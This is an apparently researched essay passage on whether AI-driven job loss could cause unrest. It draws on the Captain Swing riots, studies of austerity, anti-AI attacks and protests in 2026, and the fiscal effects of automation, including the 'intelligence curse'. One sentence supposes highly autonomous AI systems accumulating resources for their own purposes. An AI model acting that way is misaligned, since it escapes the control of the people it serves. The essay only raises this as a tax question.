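By early 1812 the Luddites had broken about 1,000 knitting frames. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, the government sent some 12,000 troops, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The attacks faded, then broke out again in 1814 and 1816. But war had also cut off export markets, and bad harvests had made bread expensive, so we cannot tell from the Luddites' history alone how much of the violence the machines caused.

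The Captain Swing riots offer a better test. Between 1830 and 1832, farm workers across 45 counties broke threshing machines, burned farm buildings and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents. They also sent threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", an invented leader. Threshing, which separates grain from husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compares 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify machines in use before the riots. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one.

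That difference could be misleading. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or something else could have encouraged both machines and riots. To separate cause from correlation, Caprettini and Voth used the soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and the share of heavy clay in the ground affected how much wheat farmers grew. Fear of riots could not change the geology. Parishes with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than parishes with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only by affecting the number of machines, then

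effect of one recorded machine ≈ 0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots

A direct comparison that adjusts for population, location and similar differences gives only 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. The larger estimate is hard to believe for a single machine. The search found about 600 machines from three decades, yet rioters attacked 514 in the second half of 1830 alone, so the records must miss many and each recorded machine may stand for several. Soil could also have affected riots in other ways, for instance by changing how much winter work there was to lose. The study is good evidence that machines caused unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

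Machines were also only part of the cause. By the paper's figures, about nine in ten parishes that rioted had no recorded machine. Some surely had machines that no newspaper mentioned, but riots also spread from parish to parish and were more common close to Elham in Kent, where they began. Riots were also more common in densely populated parishes and in those that had probably sent more men to the Napoleonic Wars, which suggests that numbers and military experience helped people to organise. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived that summer. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the outbreak to a wildfire.

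The findings about whether workers had other jobs available matter most for AI. Parishes near manufacturing towns had fewer riots, and Caprettini and Voth infer that workers who could leave for another job were less likely to riot to keep the old one. Machines had a larger effect on rioting where enclosure, the conversion of common land to private use, had already left labourers dependent on wages. Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where machines had spread, so even a modest loss of work can be enough to cause unrest among people with nothing else to live on. A larger loss may not cause unrest if people can find other jobs. If AI took over work in many occupations at once, displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move to.

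The riots did not weaken the British state. Soldiers suppressed them, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. But the rioters did gain something. *Rage Against the Machines*, Voth and Caprettini's 2017 working paper, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The abstract of the later published article does not mention this finding. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots were more likely to elect politicians who favoured widening the vote, which Parliament did in 1832.

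### Public support, budget cuts and votes

If losing a livelihood makes people desperate, public support should reduce unrest. Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun tested this in *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (2013) by comparing English counties under the system of poor relief that lasted until 1834. Counties that gave more relief had less violent disorder. This comparison is weaker than the one based on soil, because local officials decided how much to spend and may have spent more when they feared trouble. That would hide some of the benefit, but richer and calmer counties may also have spent more, which would exaggerate it.

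Thiemo Fetzer's study of rural India, *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (2020), has a stronger design, because rainfall causes the loss of income. Before India introduced a scheme that guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year, insurgent violence rose after poor monsoons. Afterwards, this link largely disappeared. People were still poor and the insurgents still had their cause, so a fairly small income may be enough to prevent a bad year from leading to violence.

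Relief does not prevent unrest if people come to see it as part of the injustice. England had poor relief in 1830, but the system was under strain, and rioters drove some of its overseers out of their parishes, as Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) recounts.

Taking support away seems especially likely to provoke unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in about 25 European countries from 1919 to 2008. When public spending was growing, a country averaged fewer than 1.5 incidents a year. The average rose to nearly 2 when the government cut spending by at least 1% of national income, and to more than 3 when it cut 5%. The pattern remains after accounting for economic growth, so recessions don't explain it. The link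 between cuts and unrest was weaker in countries where courts and legislatures could restrain the government, which fits the idea that people riot when they see no other way to be heard. However, the count gives a peaceful march the same weight as an assassination.

German voters responded to austerity by giving the Nazis more support, which did far more damage than most riots. Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes during a depression. Gregori Galofré-Vilà, Christopher Meissner, Martin McKee and David Stuckler, in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), compared about 1,000 districts over four elections. Where austerity was harsher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between districts, the Nazis' share of the vote was two to five percentage points higher. The result also holds for neighbouring districts on either side of a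 state border, which were probably similar in most other ways.

Gary King and colleagues, in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008), estimated that the largest shift to the Nazis came from shopkeepers, self-employed craftsmen and others who had become poorer but ran little risk of unemployment. By their estimate, the unemployed turned mostly to the Communists. Evidently, people don't have to lose their position to do serious political damage, and those who only fear losing it can do just as much.

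More recent shocks to work have also changed votes. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's vulnerability to robots, they used characteristics such as age, sex and education to estimate which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread. They combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country adopted robots. More vulnerable people were more likely to vote for the radical right. This method includes people who never got the factory job they would once have had, whom a study of laid-off workers would miss.

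American districts exposed to Chinese imports moved towards both political extremes, according to *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi. Mostly white districts elected more conservative Republicans, while districts where most residents belonged to minorities elected more liberal Democrats. The same economists calculated that several close states, including Michigan and Wisconsin, would have chosen Hillary Clinton in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

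Neither group of researchers measured riots, but no unrest like Captain Swing followed the spread of robots or the rise in imports. Unlike farm labourers in 1830, laid-off factory workers in Ohio could vote, and they had unemployment insurance and often disability benefits. This is the best reason to expect people who lose out from AI to turn to elections before violence. It is less reassuring about a rapid transition, because the changes from robots and imports took a decade or more and affected a limited part of the workforce. The German case also shows that an election can bring to power people who then use violence.

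### Protest and violence against AI in 2026

Attacks on people connected to AI began to attract wide attention in April 2026. On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, the city had rezoned land in his district for a $500 million data centre that he supported. By late October, the police had arrested nobody for the shooting. On 10 April, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. He had a document calling for the killing of AI executives and investors, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). He pleaded not guilty.

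In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, McCabe (2026) examined the record of anti-AI violence. According to Exame's summary, McCabe classed both attacks as terrorism but found no connection between the attackers and no coordinated campaign. Neither attack killed anyone.

Later incidents mostly involved threats and damage to property. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reported that a township treasurer in Michigan resigned in May, citing death threats, during construction of a disputed data centre. In June the American authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a sporting event at the White House. The plotters' many grievances included data centres' use of water. In July members of Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre. *Community debates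 over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats against local officials across the United States and arrests of residents at public meetings. In September vandals wrecked the Montreal offices of two AI organisations, including the research institute Mila, and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers". *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) also reported the slogan.

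The largest confrontation came in November, when protesters forced their way into a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam and climbed a crane. The police arrested between 150 and 200 people, according to CNews' *Арестованы почти 200 человек, в знак протеста прорвавшихся на площадку ЦОДа Microsoft* (2026). One officer was slightly injured, and protesters accused the police of brutality. The confrontation took place during two days of action that a European coalition had planned at 85 locations in 16 countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026). The coalition, which includes branches of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, said it had neither started nor promoted the direct action in Amsterdam, according to Gândul's *Un centru de date AI aflat în construcție în Amsterdam*. Small protests also took place in Bristol,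 Berlin, Warsaw and Zagreb.

The definition of unrest used here includes the break-ins and attacks, but not lawful rallies or council votes. By that definition, there was some unrest over AI in 2026, but it was tiny compared with the Captain Swing riots and did not threaten any government.

### Veilleux-Lepage's argument

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, thinks these incidents could be the start of something larger. Wilkins quotes him in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* as saying that "AI generates the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence." Most research on AI and terrorism examines how terrorists might use AI, but Veilleux-Lepage asks whether AI's effects on everyone else give more people reasons to turn violent.

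He groups the grievances into three kinds, and a laid-off worker may have all of them. Economic grievances come from lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the burden data centres place on people living nearby. Political grievances come from governments' failure to regulate AI or their use of it for surveillance and war. Personal grievances come from isolation, lost professional identity and direct harm, such as suicides that families attribute to chatbots.

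He thinks two features of AI make these grievances more dangerous. The first is what he calls the *accountability gap*. When an automated system denies someone a benefit or replaces a worker, often no single person made the decision. He argues that people then turn their anger on whoever or whatever is visible, such as an executive, a researcher, a councillor or a building. As executives hire guards, attackers may choose less protected targets. The second is speed, because courts, regulators and welfare systems take years or decades to change, and people who see no legitimate way to get help are more likely to consider violence. He therefore recommends making someone answerable for AI decisions, offering ways to appeal, and not treating peaceful critics as extremists.

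Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges the main objection to his theory, which is that hundreds of millions of people have some of these grievances and only a handful have attacked anyone. He answers that the grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient. Researchers can therefore use his theory to decide where to look for violence, but not to estimate how much to expect. His examples, from the Luddites to arson by radical environmentalists, are also mostly cases in which violence occurred. A fair test would include technologies that eliminated jobs without violence, such as the mechanical switchboards that replaced young American telephone operators.

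The accountability gap could also make unrest less likely. The Luddites had someone to blame because they knew which employer owned which frame. If an employer doesn't advertise a job because it expects software to do it soon, the people who would have applied may never know. They might blame a nearby data centre, as Veilleux-Lepage expects, but the evidence from Marienthal suggests that many would blame themselves and stop applying.

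### Lost jobs, fear, data centres or distrust

None of the people behind the 2026 incidents is known to have acted because AI took their job. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) reports that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had joined an online group that wanted to pause AI and had written about the risk of human extinction. The Indianapolis note was about data centres. A protester in Amsterdam gave Gândul three reasons: the water and energy data centres use, Microsoft's services to the Israeli army and American immigration police, and damage to the climate. The coalition's list of concerns did include jobs, along with housing, energy bills, mental health and surveillance.

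A case from outside the AI debate comes closer to unrest over lost livelihoods. In April 2026 a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, allegedly set fire to a distribution centre while filming himself complaining about his pay, and caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Veilleux-Lepage uses the case to illustrate what a worker displaced by automation might do, although the man did not mention AI and still had a job.

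The most systematic evidence on motives comes from The Soufan Center, a security research group that followed posts about data centres on X and Reddit for a year from July 2025. Most opposition concerned electricity and water, while fears about jobs and the economy were less prominent. Hundreds of posts, a small fraction of the total, used threatening language, and the direct threats were mostly against buildings rather than people. The number of posts surged in April 2026 and stayed high. Because the search was for posts about data centres, it would have missed people who were angry about losing a job but never mentioned data centres. The results are therefore much better evidence of what data-centre opponents care about than of why people oppose AI in general.

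Local costs, rather than fear of unemployment, can explain much of the opposition. The Soufan Center (2025) reported that in late 2025 residents at town meetings were already complaining mainly about water and energy, and data centres used up to 26% of Virginia's electricity. A family whose bills have risen has a reason to object even if AI creates jobs for everyone.

Data centres plausibly also stand in for other worries. Most people cannot influence what an AI company builds, but they can go to a council meeting and object to a building permit. The essay on AI populism in jasmi.news argues that people who feel powerless use whatever leverage they have, and that many see AI as a project imposed by a distant elite. The Soufan Center (2026) also found posts about AI that expressed anger at undemocratic decisions, corporate indifference and concentrated wealth. When Gibson told residents of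 Indianapolis that the data centre should bring 300 jobs, they kept booing. The prospect of jobs should have helped if the crowd cared most about employment, so distrust seems to explain the booing better.

Fear of losing jobs to AI is far more common than actual losses. Seven in ten Americans think AI will make work harder to find, according to a survey cited by Wilkins, but employers have attributed few layoffs to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that expecting advanced AI may cause social conflict before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. The comparison is imperfect because a riot does not make AI take anyone's job. But fear can make protests happen sooner, and the petrol-bomb attack suggests that a belief about the future can motivate violence.

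The timing also counts against job loss as the main cause of unrest so far. American employers blamed AI for far fewer job cuts in October than in May, yet protests continued, and the biggest confrontation was in another country in November. The events of 2026 are weak evidence that job loss leads to unrest. They do show that an anti-AI movement with networks, slogans and recognised targets already exists, which would make organising easier if large job losses came later.

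The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security warned in internal documents that widespread use of AI could contribute to unrest, according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026). Security agencies have reasons to report new threats early, so their warnings are weak evidence that unrest is likely.

Opponents of data centres have won several victories through normal politics. The Soufan Center reported that by July 2026 New York had introduced the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres in the United States, voters in Monterey Park, California, had banned data centres from the city, and Amsterdam had stopped new ones until at least 2030. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and several of the party's leaders said they would slow the building of AI infrastructure, according to Gândul. If a sense of exclusion drives people to violence,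 these results should reduce the risk. They do less for someone who has lost a job, because blocking a data centre in one town doesn't bring the job back.

### Would office workers act like craft workers?

The next people to lose work may be office workers, who differ from knitters and farm labourers in ways that could make unrest more or less likely. Many have savings, a partner with an income, or skills that another employer might want, so they can go longer without work before they become desperate. They also vote more, know how to use the courts and the press, and have more to lose from a criminal record. For these reasons, they seem more likely to turn to lawsuits, campaigns and protest votes than to arson.

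But their grievance could be deeper. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, in *The Politics of Social Status* (2017), found that people who felt low in social standing were more likely to support the populist right, and linked this to the declining position of men without degrees. A lawyer replaced by software loses both income and the respect that came with expertise. Filipe Campante and Davin Chor, in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (2012), pointed out that schooling had expanded quickly in Arab Spring countries while job prospects for educated people stayed poor. Education makes people more likely to take part in politics, and a lack of good work leaves them with less to lose. Frustrated graduates can also add to rivalry within elites. But most of those Arab countries had no meaningful elections, whereas graduates in a democracy could vote for change instead of protesting.

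Office workers' main weakness may be that they are hard to organise. Luddites lived near one another and belonged to the same trades, while many office workers meet their colleagues mainly on a screen, and few in the American private sector belong to unions. Those who have a union can bargain. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI to write scripts. They had leverage because studios still needed them. The Luddites also tried to act before their employers could manage without them.

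Smashing machines is also harder when the machine is a program running in a distant data centre. Workers can still obstruct it from inside their companies, and Wilkins reported that a surprising number admit to sabotaging their employer's AI. This looks more like everyday resistance by people who want to keep their jobs than the beginning of a revolt.

Young graduates who never get a first office job are more worrying than experienced staff who lose one. They have no severance pay, often no right to unemployment benefits and little to lose, and the decline in junior hiring has affected them first. Without a workplace, they are also hard to organise as workers, so any joint protest will probably come through universities, online groups and political movements. The anti-AI movement of 2026 already offers some of them an explanation for their situation and a target to protest against.

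## Whether governments keep the revenue and the will to support people

India's rural work guarantee suggests that even a modest income can help prevent violence in a bad year. To offer something similar to people who lose work to AI, a government needs the money and a reason to spend it on them. Some writers fear that governments will run short of money because fewer people will earn taxable wages. Others fear that governments will collect so much from AI profits that rulers will no longer need their people. One government could hardly have both problems at once, but some governments could have the first and others the second.

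### Growth against a shrinking tax base

Take an invented country with a national income of 100. Workers earn 60 and pay 25% of it in tax, and owners of capital earn 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 15 from work and 6 from capital, or 21 in all. With Y as national income and s as the labour share,

revenue = Y × (0.15 + 0.10s)

| Case | National income | Wages | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
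| Start | 100 | 60 | 21 |
| Labour share halves, no growth | 100 | 30 | 18 |
| Labour share halves, income grows by 17% | 117 | 35 | 21 |
| Labour share halves, income doubles | 200 | 60 | 36 |

If the labour share halves, the government loses a seventh of its revenue. Economic growth of about 17% would make up the loss, which would take eight years at 2% a year. If wages disappeared entirely, the government would still collect five-sevenths of its original revenue, and growth of 40% would make up the difference. A collapse in wages therefore doesn't bankrupt a government that can tax capital at a reasonable rate.

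Workers do much worse than the treasury, though. Once total income has grown 17%, revenue is back to 21, but wages are still only 35, down from 60. Replacing half of that loss would take about 60% of the budget. If total income doubles, wages return to 60 and the government has an extra 15 to spend, while owners' income has risen from 40 to 140. The government could then easily afford support, but it may arrive years after people needed it.

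*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of this calculation for the European Union, where taxes take 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income. In its main case, machines take over a further 5% of all tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit widens by nearly 1% of value added, a measure close to national income. Nearly all of the increase in the deficit comes from income shifting from labour to capital. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and governments collect 17.4 cents less on each euro that shifts.

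The deficit widens because people want more schooling and health care as they grow richer, and the model assumes that governments provide both. If governments held services at today's level, the deficit would narrow by 1.5% of value added. They could also expand services by 7.3% without added strain, less than the 11.3% people would want. This would strain budgets without causing a crisis, but the model has no unemployment and assumes that cash benefits grow only as fast as the economy, so it leaves out the main expense in a rapid transition.

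### How much governments rely on work

Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate income tax supplied only 11.9% of tax revenue in 2023, while personal income tax supplied about twice as much (OECD, 2025). Social security contributions, which employers and workers pay on wages, supplied roughly another quarter. Governments' reliance on taxing work is growing. The OECD reported that personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 countries in 2024, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour to meet spending pressures.

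Estimates for the American federal government are higher. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, attributes 84% of federal revenue to labour, while *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts the share at about three quarters. The RAND figure is close to the combined share of personal income and payroll taxes. Personal income taxes make up about 49% of federal tax revenue (Global Government Forum, *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*, 2026), but people also pay them on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so some of that money would keep coming in if wages fell.

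ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, doubts that the tax base will erode. The American labour share has mostly stayed between 57% and 64% since the 1950s, despite computers and the internet, and workers displaced by machines have often moved into new occupations. This record is a fair guide to the effects of gradual change, but it is less useful for predicting those of a rapid transition, because machines could not do most office work in any of those decades.

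### Where revenue could leak away

The invented government collects 15% of all capital income, but a real one may not manage to. Americans pay tax on a rise in share prices only when they sell, and their heirs can avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. A founder whose stake in an AI company grows by billions may owe nothing on the gain for decades. The think tank Third Way has pointed out that companies can also deduct what they spend on AI, so their tax bills may fall before they rise. If half of capital income went untaxed in the example, revenue would start at 18, and halving the labour share would cut it to 12.75. The economy would then have to grow by about 41%, rather than 17%, to bring revenue back to 18.

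Capital also moves between countries more easily than workers do. An AI company can assign its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay that subsidiary for the right to use it, which shifts profits there. Governments have cut taxes to compete for such companies, and the average corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019, according to OECD data reported by RegFollower. Yet companies' share of tax revenue rose from 12.4% to 17.8% over roughly the same period, according to Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century*. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals, but in January 2026 governments exempted American groups from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

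Displaced workers would also need more support. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimated for the Brookings Institution that an exceptional rise in productivity could cut the American deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. Income support, longer retirements, higher interest rates and the shift from wages to capital income could offset more than half of that gain. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, put the cost of displacement at 15% to 40% of the new tax revenue, or about $250 billion a year by 2036 in a middle case. Adding a universal payment of $3,000 a year would use up all of the new revenue.

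John Iselin of the Yale Budget Lab also expects AI to raise federal revenue, but he thinks the government will miss much of the potential gain unless it changes how it taxes capital, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). A smaller gain than hoped for is much less serious than a government being unable to pay its bills. However, these estimates assume that AI raises growth while most people keep working, so they don't cover the harsher cases in which displacement comes first.

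RAND's paper also warns that if competition drove the price of AI down to what it costs to run, AI companies would have little profit to tax, and prices across the economy might fall. The government would still owe the same number of dollars on its debt, but each dollar would be harder to raise. However, customers would keep the gains that companies didn't, so the government could tax their spending instead. The central bank could also try to stop prices from falling.

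### What governments could tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out how quickly taxes on work lose their usefulness. Let α be capital's share of income, and let ε measure how much less people work when tax lowers their take-home pay. The most a government can raise from labour, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, this limit falls from 46% of output when capital's share is 40% to 26% when that share is 70%, and to under 10% when it is 90%.

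They recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption, which people pay whether their money comes from wages, dividends or an inheritance. A permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a single 20% levy on existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage saving. They estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its other taxes. That is high, but many European countries charge more than 20%, so systems for collecting such a tax already exist.

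*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) raises the usual objection that consumption taxes fall hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they earn. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone, so anyone who spends less than average receives more than they pay in tax. This answers the objection only if the government actually makes the payments. The tax would also miss resources that highly autonomous AI systems might one day accumulate for their own purposes. In that distant case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' capital directly, at around 4% a year in a simple version of their model.

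A *token tax* is a tax on the use of language models, which process text in units called tokens that providers charge for. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding it to the provider's bill. At a tax rate of 10%, the provider would pay the government ten cents for each dollar of tokens sold. The cloud company that runs the model would check the count. If it couldn't, it would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the system. Rates would have to vary because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages and models than in others. Models that customers run on their own computers would be hard to monitor.

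Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses from the token tax, as Korinek and Lockwood advise, to avoid discouraging investment. But they also want to remove the tax advantage that leads companies to choose machines over people, and the exemption undermines that aim, because a company that replaces its clerks with AI is a business customer and would pay no token tax. The exemption makes much more sense for collecting revenue efficiently than for protecting jobs.

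Taxes on robots or computing power would reach businesses directly. Korinek and Lockwood consider them a second choice for now, because they tax equipment that makes the economy more productive. This view follows from a standard 1971 result in tax theory. It also suits AI companies, and Korinek disclosed in *Public finance in the age of AI* that he holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have also argued that such taxes can be worthwhile when they steer inventors towards technology that helps workers.

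Governments could also own part of the AI companies. A *sovereign wealth fund* (a state investment fund) that held AI shares would earn more if wages collapsed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a proposal to collect tax in shares instead of cash. Ownership would also partly address tax avoidance, because shareholders benefit from profits wherever the company books them. But the government would have to get the shares before they became expensive, and it would lose money if the AI boom collapsed.

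All of these options take time to introduce. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) described earlier innovations in public finance, such as the modern income tax and value added tax, as sometimes belated responses to major economic shifts. After the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, the United States took 18 years and a constitutional amendment to bring it back. Expanding the tax was much faster. During the Second World War, Congress extended it from about 4 million people to more than 40 million in six years.

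### Countries with no AI companies to tax

A country whose AI comes from abroad has a harder time keeping its revenue. In the worked example, if the 30 that workers lose goes to a foreign AI company that pays no local tax, revenue falls to 13.5, more than a third below where it began. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the foreign-owned share of AI software and patents determines which taxes still work. Bastani and colleagues found that foreign ownership could put pressure on European budgets even if public services didn't grow.

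Countries that sell office work to foreigners are especially exposed. The Philippines earns roughly 8% of its national income from call centres and similar services, which employ about 1.8 million people. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, the bank saves money in New York and the AI company earns a profit in California. The Philippine government loses the tax on the workers' pay and on much of their spending. The country also loses dollars it needs to buy imports and repay foreign debts.

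Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a remedy for this kind of inequality, because the money would go to the country where people use the AI rather than the country that hosts it. The idea is practical. The Philippines has charged a 12% tax on foreign digital services since 2025. But a token tax would not make up for the lost call centre, because the bank's American customers would be using the AI in the United States. Powerful governments can also object. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

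Company taxes offer limited protection. They supply about 21% of tax revenue in both Africa and Asia and the Pacific, more than the world average, according to Fair Tax Mark. In the countries covered by OECD data, multinationals paid an average of 47.1% of corporate tax in 2022. If a government depends on a few foreign employers and they leave, it can lose both the jobs and the tax revenue.

The effect could still be positive on balance. Cheap AI might provide advice in poor countries that have too few doctors, teachers and engineers, and it could help small firms sell abroad. The Philippine industry was still adding jobs in 2024. But a poor country could lose export income well before cheaper services made its own economy more productive, and it can't borrow to cover the shortfall as easily as the United States can. Revenue seems most likely to fall, rather than just grow less than hoped,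 in countries like these.

### The intelligence curse

A government that solves its revenue problem may still lose interest in its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), named after this problem, argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because they produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state that taxes work has a financial interest in schools, roads, fair courts and a safety net, because healthy and educated people earn more. If AI did the work, spending on people would bring in nothing, so the state would have a strong financial reason to spend on data centres instead.

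Drago and Laine compare this future to a rentier state, which lives off a resource such as oil. Norway gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of revenue that comes from AI companies. If rich countries come to depend on these companies as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, the resource curse is taking hold. They expect it to be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil states still need some workers and know that their oil may run out.

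*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that rulers have been limited by their need for citizens to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and run the courts and offices. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, for example, and officials can decline to apply a cruel rule. The paper argues that these limits weaken one by one as AI takes over these roles, even if nobody plans to seize power. Elections could continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, and the public's influence would fade without any obvious moment at which to object.

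Both works treat voting as less secure than it looks, because people won the vote partly when states needed their labour and military service. But Agustina Paglayan found in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021) that most countries expanded primary schooling before they became democratic. She has argued elsewhere that rulers often built schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. If so, rulers invested in people partly because they feared them, and that motive could outlast the need for workers.

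The intelligence curse has difficulty explaining public support for pensioners. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet OECD governments spend about 8% of national income on their pensions, and politicians who propose cuts usually suffer for it politically because pensioners are numerous and vote. A defender of the theory could reply that workers accept paying for pensions because they expect to receive one themselves, and that this bargain would end if people no longer worked. That is a reasonable reply, but owners of AI companies would be a tiny minority of voters, and a majority without jobs would have strong reason to vote for support. The curse therefore depends on people losing political power as well as economic value.

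### What oil states show

Michael Ross gave the best-known evidence for an oil curse in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, hand out jobs and benefits, and pay for larger security forces, so people have less reason to demand a say in government and face more danger if they do.

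Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that bad government may cause oil dependence, because a badly governed country may fail to build any other industry. So they followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make a country less democratic than it would otherwise have been. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and found a harmful effect after about 1980. By then, many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept the profits.

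If the harm from oil wealth comes from rulers controlling the profits, a government that owned or tightly controlled its AI companies would be more at risk than one that taxed private companies. But the owners of private AI companies might gain leverage over a government that depended on those companies. The companies can also move abroad, unlike oil fields.

Ross's findings are about democracy, but a state can support its people generously while giving them little say. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s and earned similar amounts per person from oil and gas in later decades, and each kept the same autocrat for most of that time. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to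 109, and the president's circle took most of the money. Irwin and colleagues' claim that most Omanis live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Oman's rulers fought a serious rebellion in Dhofar until the mid-1970s and had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat of revolt would help people in an AI economy, because surveillance and armed drones might make revolt hopeless. They may be right about a dictatorship with advanced AI. The comparison still shows that how a ruler treats people doesn't depend only on whether the ruler needs their taxes.

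Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its welfare state is among the most generous in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press long before it found oil in 1969, as the economist Steinar Holden has stressed. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. Even so, an established democracy can still erode. Venezuela had held competitive elections for four decades before an elected government, rich in oil revenue, dismantled the checks on its power.

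Ireland may be a closer match for an AI economy. About a quarter of its tax revenue comes from corporation tax, and ten companies, mostly American technology and drug firms, have paid around half of that in recent years. Ireland remains a democracy with a substantial welfare state. But these companies employ many people there, so the case doesn't show what would happen if they employed almost no one.

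On this evidence, the intelligence curse is a serious concern for countries that are already autocratic or have weak institutions. Rich democracies probably have more time, because none of the research on oil suggests that voters there lose their influence within a few years of a change in revenue. But no state in that research could replace its soldiers and officials with machines, so the research can't show what would happen in one that could.

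### American payments in 2020

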